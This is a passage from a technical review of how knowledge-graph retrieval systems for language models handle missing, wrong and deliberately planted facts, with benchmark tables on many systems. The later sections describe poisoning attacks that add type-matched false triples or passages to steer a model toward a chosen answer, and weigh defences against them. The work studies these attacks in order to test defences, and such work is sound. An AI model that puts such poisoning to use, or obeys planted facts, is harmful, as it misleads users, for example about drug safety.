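where F[t, r] counts how often entities of that type occur with that relation. Suppose drugs in a larger graph occur 1,000 times with some relation, and 400 of these are "interacts with". The relation then scores 0.4 for warfarin, even if warfarin has no interaction edge of its own. The embedding model might propose aspirin, ibuprofen and a dozen other drugs, and the language model would choose among them.

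In a separate WebQSP test with 80% of the crucial triples deleted, the type statistics kept the correct relation among the model's choices for 77.0% of questions, compared with 10.5% when the model could choose only from relations still attached to the entity. Finding the correct entity is harder than finding the relation. On average, the embedding model ranked the correct entity 2nd with the complete graph, 15th after 40% deletion and 51st after 80%. About nine in ten of XoG's wrong answers on WebQSP at 40% deletion occurred because the retrieved paths didn't contain the correct answer.

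*Explore-over-Graph* also has results with much newer models than the earlier studies used. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model and questions | No graph | XoG, complete graph | XoG, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebQSP | 76.0 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5, CWQ | 54.1 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4, WebQSP | 76.4 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4, CWQ | 55.5 | 72.0 | 64.7 |
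| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

With 40% of the crucial triples missing, XoG beat the same model without a graph in every comparison, whereas ToG didn't with the two newest models. XoG's margin ranged from 1.6 points, for GPT-3.5 on both WebQSP and CWQ, to 9.2 points, so *Explore-over-Graph* overstates it by describing the no-graph scores as well below XoG's. When 80% were missing, XoG with GPT-3.5 scored 72.3% on WebQSP and 48.7% on CWQ, which is worse than GPT-3.5 did without a graph.

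With GPT-3.5 and 40% deletion, XoG leads GoG by 11.0 points on WebQSP, but a different version of GPT-3.5 or a different way of scoring could account for the whole lead. GoG's score comes from the 2024 paper, in which GPT-3.5 scored only 62.2% without a graph, compared with 76.0% in the newer paper. The GPT-4 results are a fairer comparison because the no-graph scores in the two papers nearly match. With GPT-4, XoG leads by 3.2 points on WebQSP and 4.3 on CWQ.

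The claim in XoG's abstract that it recovers facts from the graph "rather than LLM parametric knowledge" is only partly true, because the language model sees the candidates' names and can pick the one it remembers. On WebQSP at 40% deletion, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.8% when the system took the embedding model's top candidate instead of letting the language model choose. The language model's choice clearly helps, but the test doesn't show whether it relies on the question's wording or on memory. Hiding the names, as in the main BRINK tests, would help to separate the two.

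XoG also uses fewer tokens than PoG, the most similar system. At 40% deletion, the reduction was 33% per WebQSP question (5,634 tokens instead of 8,409) and 22% per CWQ question. It was much smaller on complete graphs, where PoG needs less searching. But XoG has to train its embeddings beforehand, which took about five hours for Freebase on one high-end graphics processor.

On BRINK, which deletes only facts that mined rules can recover, XoG's F1 score with GPT-3.5 fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when facts were missing. The next-best untrained system fell to 0.40. The best trained system still scored 0.68, but its training questions came from the same rules as the test questions.

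### Searching in text

A text search can find facts that neither the graph nor the model contains, and it can restore details that a triple leaves out. *A2RAG* (2026) warns that an answer from the graph alone can look plausible but be wrong when an important qualifier is missing. For example, the relation "interacts with" doesn't record a dose or how serious the interaction is.

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, use three copies of a language model to combine text with a graph. The system splits a question into parts. For each part, one copy searches the graph and another searches Wikipedia. The third, the judge, compares their answers and reasoning and chooses the next question.

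Liu and colleagues tested this system, DoM, on 200 new questions about facts that are missing from Freebase because the world has changed or the graph never had them. Using DeepSeek-V3, DoM answered 84.5% correctly, GoG 49.5%, and the model without a graph 51.0%. But they wrote the questions from Wikipedia text, and DoM searches Wikipedia while GoG doesn't. Much of DoM's 35-point lead over GoG probably comes from access to the questions' source rather than from the debate. On the older questions with 40% of the crucial triples deleted, DoM led GoG by only 1.6 points on CWQ and 3.6 on WebQSP.

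DoM used about 10% more tokens than GoG and took 17% longer. The model answers from memory when either search finds too little, and again at the end if the collected evidence is insufficient. A user can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the graph, Wikipedia or the model's memory.

### Correct edges that no passage supports

A cautious system could search for text to confirm each generated triple and reject those without support. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* tests whether this method separates true triples from false ones. The researchers deleted 20% or 40% of the crucial triples for samples of 300 questions from CWQ and WebQSP. Because they knew which triples they had deleted, they could check whether a generated triple was correct separately from whether any text supported it.

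They compared seven methods, all using Qwen2.5-7B and, where a method searches text, the same 6,040 Wikipedia articles. The scores are exact matches at 40% deletion:

| Method | Source of missing facts | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Memory | 13.0% | 39.7% |
| Vector RAG | Passages similar to the question | 7.7% | 33.7% |
| Self-RAG | Passages that the model also critiques | 4.0% | 22.3% |
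| HippoRAG | Passages found through a graph built from the text | 5.3% | 22.0% |
| ToG | Remaining paths in the graph | 10.7% | 20.7% |
| GoG | Triples from the model | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| TGComplete | Triples from text, after a check | 38.3% | 68.3% |

TGComplete is the study's own system. At a missing edge it searches for passages, extracts a candidate entity and rejects it if it conflicts with the graph. The conflict check covers only relations that allow a single value, such as a date of birth. Otherwise, the candidate gets a score

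$$s = 0.35\,s_{\text{sources}} + 0.65\,s_{\text{model}}$$

The first term rises to a maximum of 1 as more articles mention both entities. The second is 1 if the model judges that the text establishes the triple, 0.6 if it is uncertain and 0 if it judges that the text doesn't. TGComplete accepts a score of at least 0.5, so a clear "yes" or "no" from the model decides the outcome regardless of how many articles mention both entities. After a rejection, the system searches again up to twice, with the same threshold.

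Between 76% and 96% of the correct edges had no supporting passage, even after the researchers searched every article for a mention of both entities and had a second model judge whether the text supported the relation. Many of the matches were accidental. The only text linking English to Cyprus, for instance, mentioned "James II of Cyprus", which doesn't establish that people speak English there.

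An edge can be correct but unsupported because graphs and prose record facts differently. Freebase often represents an event with an extra node that joins its participants, place and dates, and no article would mention that node. Other facts are database identifiers, involve obscure entities or require combining several documents. A drug label might list aspirin in a table that doesn't repeat the word "warfarin". The search covered only Wikipedia and required a single article to support each whole edge, so a broader search might find support for more edges.

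### More answers or more checkable answers

Rejecting unsupported edges should make a system's reasoning easier to check, at the cost of losing some true facts. The results for GoG, which accepts every triple it generates, and TGComplete at 40% deletion are:

| | GoG, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | GoG, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Share matching a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
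| Share of deleted triples recovered | 8.8% | 6.5% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Share with clear support in text | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

The first two rows imply that TGComplete added about 24 matching edges on CWQ and GoG only 13, yet the third row shows GoG recovering more. The study must have counted matches differently for that row, so the evidence for lower recovery is weaker than it looks.

TGComplete's higher share of correct edges also doesn't prove that its check works. On CWQ, text supported only 4% of GoG's correct edges and the same share of its incorrect ones, so support didn't help distinguish them. TGComplete takes its candidates from text, and they may be better than GoG's even before the check. The check also discards many true facts. On CWQ, 24.4% of the edges it rejected were correct, and on WebQSP 50.2% were, under a broader definition that also accepts triples still in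 the graph.

This caution had no detectable effect on the final answers. TGComplete scored 1.0 point lower than GoG on CWQ and 4.3 points higher on WebQSP. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a loss of up to 5.7 points on CWQ remains possible. Only 3.4% of GoG's correct answers on CWQ depended on an unsupported edge that GoG had added, while 66.1% were reachable through the remaining graph and 30.5% came directly from the model.

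Having more checkable edges didn't make the answers easier to verify, either. Two people who examined 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them could verify 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of GoG's. An organisation that needs an audit trail should therefore require support for the answer itself as well as for each added edge, and would have to accept that a system like this withholds many true facts. For a general assistant, an answer from memory, labelled as such, still seems the better choice. Stronger models may generate more correct triples, which could strengthen the case for memory, but the study tested only Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.

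### Whether models decline

A system that may use only its graph should decline when the graph doesn't support an answer, but models often answer anyway. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) required the model to choose its answers from the retrieved part of the graph or reply "unknown". On the CWQ test questions, 55.1% of its responses were wrong answers and 23.1% were refusals. On the easier WebQSP questions, 46.2% were wrong answers and 5.8% were refusals. These figures don't separate out the questions whose answers were missing from the retrieved part, so some of the wrong answers may be reasoning errors rather than failures to decline.

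As a remedy, Sawczyn and colleagues trained a small network to flag answers that are probably wrong, based on the graph around each one. Sending the flagged answers back to the model for another attempt raised its F1 score by 13.0 to 14.5 points. Training the detector requires examples of right and wrong answers, and they trained a new one for each combination of model and retrieval method.

Another approach is to check the evidence before the model answers. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues that a system can't leave this check to the answering model, which often falls back on outdated memory when the passages are insufficient. For example, a passage about warfarin's uses is relevant to a question about warfarin and aspirin but doesn't answer it.

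Better reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fail on unanswerable questions. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), such models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still not decline to answer. Neither study is specific to graphs, but both suggest that a model may answer even when it recognises that information is missing.

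The wording of a refusal also matters. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes between topics missing from its knowledge base and topics it covers without the necessary fact. For the missing warfarin edge, a refusal that made this distinction would tell the user that the graph covers warfarin but not its interaction with aspirin.

To test refusals, an evaluator needs questions whose answers are in the graph, questions whose answers can be inferred from it, and questions that the graph can't answer in either way. The refusal rate for each group shows whether a system refuses too readily or never refuses. The XoG results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't show this, because the scoring counts only correct answers and so treats a refusal the same as a false statement.

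## Testing a model that is given wrong facts

When a KG-RAG system retrieves a false triple, the model may repeat it, reject it and answer from memory, or make no use of it. A model that rejects the false triple can get the same score as one that never uses the graph, so a score on an altered graph doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

### Five kinds of wrong triple

| Fault | True triple | Triple the system receives |
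|---|---|---|
| Vague relation | (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin) | (warfarin, associated with, aspirin) |
| Wrong endpoint of the right type | (warfarin, belongs to class, vitamin K antagonists) | (warfarin, belongs to class, platelet aggregation inhibitors) |
| Opposite relation | (warfarin, treats, venous thrombosis) | (warfarin, causes, venous thrombosis) |
| Irrelevant node | (warfarin, treats, venous thrombosis) | (warfarin, treats, Lake Ontario) |
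| Planted falsehood | (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin) | (warfarin, safe to take with, aspirin) |

The vague triple isn't false, but it no longer supports an answer about interactions, so the expected answer is the same as for a missing fact. An irrelevant node is the easiest fault to catch, because a program that checks entity types can reject a lake where a disease belongs, but a wrong endpoint of the right type passes that check. A planted falsehood can take any of these forms, but somebody chose it to produce a particular answer and may have added other triples that are consistent with it.

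### Faults in graphs that language models build

Many developers now have a language model extract the triples from documents, and cheaper models make more mistakes. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, checked such triples by hand for 600 questions from three multi-hop benchmarks, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. Different models made the same kinds of mistake in different proportions. These included missing links, dropped dates, vague relations, relations between the wrong entities and reversed meanings. In one example, a model turned a report that found no link between a drug and stroke into a triple linking the two.

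Their remedy, CS-RAG, treats the graph as an index to the documents. For the question about which larger group warfarin's class belongs to, it would work like this:

1. A language model turns the question into triples with blanks, (warfarin, belongs to class, ?class) and (?class, subclass of, ?group), and writes three or four wordings of each relation.
2. The system finds warfarin in the graph and keeps the ten neighbouring triples whose relations best match those wordings. A second model scores them, and the best five or seven remain.
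3. If the scores favour a few candidates clearly enough, the system fills in the blank and moves on to the next triple. Otherwise it searches the documents for that step.
4. The answering model receives the relevant passages from the documents.

The check in the third step converts the scores into probabilities p and calculates the effective number of candidates:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

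Three equally likely candidates give 3. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The system accepts values up to 1.5, 1.6 or 2.0, depending on the benchmark. A low value means that one candidate clearly stands out, but that candidate may be false. If the only class triple for warfarin is false, its probability is still 1 and it passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. GPT-4o-mini judged that between 82% and 95% of the steps that passed had at least one candidate supported by the evidence.

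They tested the system on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, with graphs from five different models. The table shows how F1 changed between the graph from the smallest model, Qwen-3-1.7B, and the one from GPT-4o-mini:

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 2.4 → 9.7 | 10.4 → 18.4 | 4.8 → 26.9 |
| HippoRAG2 | 17.6 → 42.2 | 47.8 → 60.3 | 22.8 → 64.7 |
| GFM-RAG | 17.4 → 40.9 | 60.2 → 76.9 | 28.5 → 68.0 |
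| NeuroPath | 22.8 → 43.5 | 60.0 → 73.2 | 34.2 → 64.9 |
| CS-RAG | 41.9 → 45.1 | 68.8 → 71.0 | 66.4 → 69.8 |

CS-RAG depended far less on the quality of the graph. With the better graph, though, GFM-RAG and NeuroPath both beat it on 2WikiMultihopQA.

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged the GPT-4o-mini graphs. They altered each triple with a probability of 10% to 50%, either throughout the graph or only within two edges of the entities in the question, and repeated every setting five times. They made relations vague by substituting phrases such as "associated with". They created wrong endpoints by swapping in another entity, of the same type where they knew the type, for example changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris. They created opposite relations using a fixed list of pairs, such as "parent" and "child". CS-RAG's F1 stayed almost flat, while the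 other systems' scores fell, generally faster when the faults were close to the question's entities.

The program picked among these three faults at random within the same run, so the results don't show which does the most harm. Some of the listed pairs also aren't opposites, such as "director" and "actor", since one person can be both in the same film.

Much of CS-RAG's stability comes from avoiding the graph. With the graph from the smallest model, only 14% to 18% of the steps passed the check, and the rest relied on the documents. Relaxing the threshold on MuSiQue until 81% of steps used the graph lowered F1 from 45.1 to 35.2. The answering model also reads passages rather than triples, and the injected faults did not change the passages. This design is sensible when the source documents are still available, but the results give little evidence about what a model does with a false triple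 in its prompt. A run with the documents and no graph would have shown how much the graph contributed.

### False facts compared with missing ones

An early comparison did put the damaged triples in the prompt. Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, gave ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, a small part of Wikidata containing the path to the answer and some neighbouring facts. They then deleted between 10% and 90% of the nodes, or replaced them with unrelated ones. The two larger question sets, with 2,000 questions each, gave these exact-match scores:

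| Model and questions | Intact | 90% deleted | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 50.6% | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| Vicuna 13B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 17.5% |
| Vicuna 7B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 32.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| ChatGPT, KQAPro | 54.0% | 19.9% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna 13B, KQAPro | 32.8% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| Vicuna 7B, KQAPro | 27.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that false facts do more harm than missing ones. The differences here are at most 1.6 points, and in one case missing facts did more harm, so they could easily be noise. The only large difference, 8.1 points for ChatGPT, comes from a third set of 64 questions and equals about five answers.

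The small gap makes sense because a random node is often of the wrong type. A model can disregard the claim that warfarin treats Lake Ontario, and it then performs as it would if the triple were missing. Replacing the correct disease with a believable wrong one would probably do more damage.

With 90% of the nodes replaced, ChatGPT lost 65% of its LC-QuAD 2.0 score, Vicuna 7B lost 64% and Vicuna 13B lost 59%, which shows no clear effect of model size. Because ChatGPT lost the most points, Dai and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less robust, but ChatGPT started with the highest score. In another experiment, they asked the same models questions without any graph, but they don't compare those scores with the ones for damaged graphs, so a reader can't tell whether a mostly false graph was worse than none.

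### True facts about the wrong entity

A graph can be entirely correct and still supply the wrong facts. If a system links "Coumadin" to coumarin, a plant compound with a similar name, it will retrieve true triples that don't answer the question. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S-Path-RAG*, tried to limit this problem by keeping several candidate entities for each name. Each candidate v has a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the system reduces the weight α of any path p that runs through doubtful ones:

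$$\tilde{\alpha}_p = \alpha_p \prod_{v \in p} c_v^{\rho}$$

With ρ = 1, a path through two entities with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 keeps 45% of its weight.

Fu and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the correct entities with one of the top three wrong candidates. They ran 1,000 questions five times in each condition. S-Path-RAG kept 92.1% of its original F1, and RoG kept 80.5%. Each figure covers the whole range, so we can't tell how much worse either system gets as the share of replaced entities rises from 20% to 80%.

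They also removed the correct entity altogether and report an F1 of 78.3% for S-Path-RAG and 65.2% for GNN-RAG. If 78.3% is an ordinary F1 score, it is about the same as S-Path-RAG's 78.2 on WebQSP with nothing removed, so removing the correct entity did not lower the score. It may instead be a percentage of the original score, like the 92.1%. Each test has only one baseline, and the two baselines differ, so we can't rank the three systems from these results.

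### Accuracy that survives a ruined graph

Some models keep their accuracy even when nearly every fact in the graph is wrong. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) showed this with two models, RN and MHGRN. Both combine BERT, which processes the question, with a network that processes ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). The researchers trained each model with the true graph, froze its weights, then altered every edge in the graph and tested the model again.

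They swapped relations between edges, replaced each relation with the least plausible one, reconnected edges to other entities, or deleted all but ten edges. They also trained a program to choose replacement relations that made the facts implausible but kept the model's accuracy high. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
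|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT only) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| True | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edges reconnected | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations chosen by the program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph's contribution set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

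On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, no alteration to the graph made much difference. A model that does just as well with ten edges as with the full graph isn't getting its advantage from the facts in the graph, though a tester without the other two comparisons might call it robust.

For the last row, the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros, and the models still beat BERT alone by 2.8 and 4.4 points. Part of the improvement must therefore come from how the combined models were set up or trained. The improvement may also be unstable. Two of the same researchers, working with a different team, later tested BERT with MHGRN on OpenBookQA and got 53.2% with the graph and 53.6% without it.

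On CommonsenseQA, however, the simple alterations removed the graph's benefit, so the models did depend on its contents. The program's alterations preserved about half of the benefit, but only because the researchers rewarded it for finding changes that kept the answers correct. This shows that some badly distorted graphs still work, but ordinary errors could still do harm.

Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the graph paths that MHGRN had relied on most for questions it got right. Paths from the true graph scored only about 0.1 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and paths from the altered graph scored about the same. The raters agreed only slightly, but their low ratings are a reason not to accept such a path as an explanation of the answer.

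An average can also hide how often the graph matters. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, compared models with and without a graph on each question, without altering any facts. For a correct answer option, the graph's usefulness is

$$s = p_{\text{graph}} - p_{\text{no graph}}$$

where p is the probability that each model gives to that option. For a wrong option the sign is reversed. With one pair of models on CommonsenseQA, the results were:

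| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 46.0% |
| Only the model with the graph right | 10.6% |
| Only the model without the graph right | 9.4% |
| Both models wrong | 33.9% |

The graph's net benefit was 1.2 points, although one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions. The two middle rows represent 132 and 117 of the 1,241 test questions, which gives a McNemar's statistic of about 0.9, well short of significance. The graph may not explain all of those differences, because two separately trained models would disagree on some questions anyway.

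Chan and colleagues trained a system to predict when the graph would help, which improved accuracy by up to 2.8 points in other comparisons. For this pair, it did no better than always using the graph (56.7%). Choosing perfectly whether to use the graph for each answer option would have given 68.6%.

### True graph, altered graph, no graph

To find out whether a model uses the facts it receives, a tester can ask every question three times: with the true graph, with the altered graph and with no graph. These made-up scores show how to read the results:

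| True graph | Altered graph | No graph | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The model ignores the graph or already knows the answers |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | The graph helps, but not through the facts that the tester altered |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | The model uses true facts and falls back on memory when they are false |
| 90% | 40% | 70% | The model abandons correct memories for false facts |

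The OpenBookQA results follow the second pattern. The third pattern is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have followed none of the false facts, or it may have followed some and found other answers in the triples that were still true. To help distinguish these cases, the tester takes the individual questions that the model answers correctly without a graph and counts how often it switches to the false answer in the altered triple. Any other wrong answer is more likely to come from confusion or chance.

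Both graph runs should use the same instructions and the same number of triples, and the tester should confirm that the altered triple reached the prompt. For a model with a trained graph component, "no graph" can mean either a separate model trained without a graph or the same model with the graph's contribution set to zero. Their scores can differ by several points, as they did on OpenBookQA, so both are worth reporting.

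Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, used this three-way comparison on newer models, with text passages instead of triples. They turned MMLU questions into short reference articles, had a language model corrupt them in four ways, and tested five models on 700 of the questions. The system retrieved up to five passages for each question. The table shows three kinds of corruption at the middle of three severity levels:

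| Model | No passages | True | Wrong answer stated | Contradiction added | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 73.3% | 88.4% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.9% | 41.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 59.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 35.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 96.7% |

With true passages, all five models performed almost equally well. With passages that stated a wrong answer, they all did worse than with no passages, though the difference was small for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% with no passages to 29.9% with false ones. Without passages, it had answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that knowing the right answer is not enough to resist false evidence.

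The filler test also has a problem, because the filler passages probably still revealed the answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.7% with filler and 42.3% with no passage. Yang and colleagues describe the filler as related to the topic but uninformative, and attribute the high scores to models easily discarding it. But a model that discards a passage should score about the same as it does with none. Some of the contradictory passages may also have revealed the answer, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with them than with no passage.

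When the system could retrieve any version of an article, about 79% of the passages were corrupted, but accuracy was between 75% and 95%. This is much better than the worst results above, perhaps because one true passage can be enough. The filler that contained the answer may also have raised accuracy. The same experiment with triples could turn out differently, because a triple has no surrounding text that might reveal the mistake.

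### When the model should follow the graph

*RAGSTRESS* counts it as a failure when a model follows a false passage, which is reasonable for questions with well-established answers. In other cases the model should let the graph override its memory, because otherwise the graph would be pointless. For example, a hospital's graph may contain a local dosing rule that was never public, or record that Coumadin's Canadian seller stopped selling it after the model's training ended.

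Predictability is another reason to prefer the graph. If the model answers from what it learned in training whenever that conflicts with the graph, the people who correct the graph can't know which corrections will change the model's answers.

The argument for having a model resist the facts it is given is that graphs contain mistakes and people can tamper with them. If a triple states that aspirin is safe to take with warfarin, what the model learned in training about the bleeding risk may be the last check before a patient reads the answer. Accepting a false triple like this one could also do far more harm than rejecting a true one, since a user left in doubt can ask a pharmacist.

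A model often can't distinguish a false fact in its input from a true one that is newer than its training data. If training ended in 2019, a true triple saying that Coumadin sales ended in 2020 conflicts with what the model learned, just as a forged triple would. Dates and sources help distinguish the two cases. The kind of fact also helps, because a drug's seller changes more often than its class. Where the stakes are high, the best response may be to report both the supplied fact and the learned one and say that they conflict.

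A fair test therefore needs true updates as well as falsehoods, all of which contradict something the model states without the graph. If F is the share of updates that the model follows and R is the share of falsehoods that it resists, a simple summary is

$$B = \frac{F + R}{2}$$

A model that always follows the graph has F = 100% and R = 0%, and one that always answers from memory has the reverse, so both score 50%. A model that follows 90% of updates and resists 70% of falsehoods scores 80%. F and R should still appear separately, because a hospital and a news service might weigh them differently. Both sets of triples should have the same format, since the model may otherwise be reacting to the format. They should also include the dates and sources that the real system would show, since the model may otherwise have no basis for telling updates from falsehoods.

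Experiments have found that models can rely too much on either their memory or the text they are given. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models relied too much on memory when names in the text had been substituted, and a later one in which the same models could follow the text or keep to their memorised answers, depending on how the conflict was presented. Their own results show that newer models often accept false text, but they didn't test text that correctly updates what a model has learned. A model could therefore score well on their benchmark either by recognising false text or by ignoring any text that contradicts its memory.

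### Planted facts

Tests with random errors don't reliably predict the effect of deliberate ones, because an attacker needs to affect only the questions that matter to them. Altering 1% of a graph of 20 million triples at random changes 200,000 triples but may miss the one about warfarin and aspirin. An attacker who wants to change the answer about those drugs can alter just a handful of triples. Poisoning training data is a separate problem because it puts the false fact in the model's weights.

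*RAG Safety* (2025) studies attacks that add false triples to the graph behind a KG-RAG system. The researchers choose a wrong answer to each question beforehand and add triples that support it. This separates the effect of the attack from the system's ordinary mistakes, since a system that has failed to find the evidence is unlikely to give that particular answer. It would still give that answer occasionally, so the fair measure is how much more often the answer appears with the false triples than without them.

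The chosen answers are also of the type the question calls for. According to *RAG Safety*, a model would probably reject an answer of the wrong type, such as a person or an event when the question is about something else, even if the system retrieved the triple. This is consistent with the experiments by Dai and colleagues, in which random nodes had little effect. Because the chosen answers have the right type, a filter based on entity types would miss these attacks.

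To judge a poisoning result, a reader needs to know what access the attacker had and whether the attacker knew the questions and the retrieval method in advance. Anyone can propose an edit to a public graph such as Wikidata, but changing a hospital's private graph requires an insider or a break-in. The number of planted triples per question is more informative than their share of the graph, because a tiny share of a large graph can still be dozens of triples about one drug.

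Research on poisoned text is further along. Yang and colleagues mention the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time, and a 2025 benchmark that tested 13 attacks against 7 defences. They also describe RobustRAG, a defence that gets a separate answer from each passage and then combines them, which limits the influence of a few bad passages. This method would be harder to apply to a graph, because many facts appear in only one triple, and if that triple is false, there are no correct ones to offset it.

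Other checks also have limits. A program can flag a second value for a relation that allows only one, but the conflict doesn't show which value is false, and there is no conflict if the attacker has also deleted the true triple. Comparing each triple with source documents would probably catch the claim that aspirin is safe with warfarin, since the drug label contradicts it. But in the Wikipedia experiments with generated triples, most of the correct triples had no supporting passage, so rejecting every unsupported triple would discard many true facts.

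A test of any defence should therefore also run it on the clean graph and on a set of true updates. A filter that blocks every planted triple about warfarin is of little use if it also blocks a correction to the drug's list of interactions.

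## Testing for damage done during development

Deleting a false triple from a graph doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it. To measure the damage, a tester usually needs to compare that model with a second one trained on correct facts.

### How graph facts get into a model

Developers can teach a model the triple (warfarin, belongs to class, vitamin K antagonists) in several ways:

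| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Training text | The sentence "Warfarin is a vitamin K antagonist", among many other documents |
| Added training objective | Both names, with the task of choosing the relation that joins them |
| Graph embedding | A vector for warfarin, computed from its triples, alongside the word "warfarin" |
| Fine-tuning question | "What class of drug is warfarin?" with the answer "vitamin K antagonists" |

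The triple may already be false in the graph. Many medical graphs are built by programs that extract relations from published papers, so an error from a misread sentence or a fake paper can reach the model by any of these methods. The method also affects which questions expose the error. If the fine-tuning questions only ask for a drug's class, a tester who asks which drugs belong to a false class may miss the error because of the reversal curse.

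### Training matched models

To measure how a set of triples affected a model, a tester trains several copies of it. For triples that give the classes of 100 drugs, one copy is trained on the correct classes, another on false ones, and a third on neutral text of the same length. The amount and order of training, the settings and the random seed stay the same. Training another copy on the correct classes with a different seed is also useful, because even two sound models disagree on some questions by chance.

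The tester then asks every copy about:

- *Affected facts*, such as warfarin's class.
- *Related facts*, such as whether warfarin and acenocoumarol belong to the same class. A model that has absorbed a false class for warfarin should answer "no".
- *Unrelated tasks*, such as a general exam.

The tester can interpret the scores on the affected facts in the same way as scores from tests with a true graph, an altered graph and no graph.

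Comparing the damaged copy with the original model instead can be very misleading. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, on documents that gave the wrong capital cities for some countries. Its accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU fell by 4.39 points. But a copy trained on the same documents with the true capitals fell by 4.08 points:

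$$\underbrace{A_{\text{false}}-A_{\text{original}}}_{-4.39} = \underbrace{A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{original}}}_{-4.08} + \underbrace{A_{\text{false}}-A_{\text{true}}}_{-0.31}$$

Almost all of the loss came from the extra training, which removes some of a model's existing knowledge. The remaining 0.31 points could easily be chance.

### Wrong facts in older models

*Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares training on correct facts with training on false ones in three models. BERT learned from Wikipedia paragraphs, ERNIE received graph embeddings from Wikidata, and K-Adapter was trained to identify relations between Wikidata entities. Cao and colleagues altered between 84% and 93% of the training items by factual or ontological substitution. Factual substitution replaces an entity with another of the same type, as in "Bill Gates is the CEO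 of Apple", while ontological substitution replaces it with one of a different type, as in "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple".

They trained each model on the true and altered versions, then fine-tuned it for a range of tasks, with five random seeds for each. Some of the scores were:

| Model and test | True facts | Factual substitution | Ontological substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LAMA | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
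| ERNIE, LAMA | 29.21 | 25.31 | 25.67 |
| BERT, Natural Questions | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
| BERT, FEVER | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
| BERT, GLUE | 80.26 | 80.07 | 80.18 |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 88.41 | 86.88 | 85.15 |
| K-Adapter, TACRED | 70.81 | 70.47 | 70.44 |

LAMA asks a model to fill in the missing word in a factual sentence. The other tests cover question answering, fact-checking, general language understanding and identifying relations in text. Apart from LAMA, only FewRel showed a statistically significant loss. Cao and colleagues attribute that loss to leakage, because FewRel and ERNIE both draw on Wikidata.

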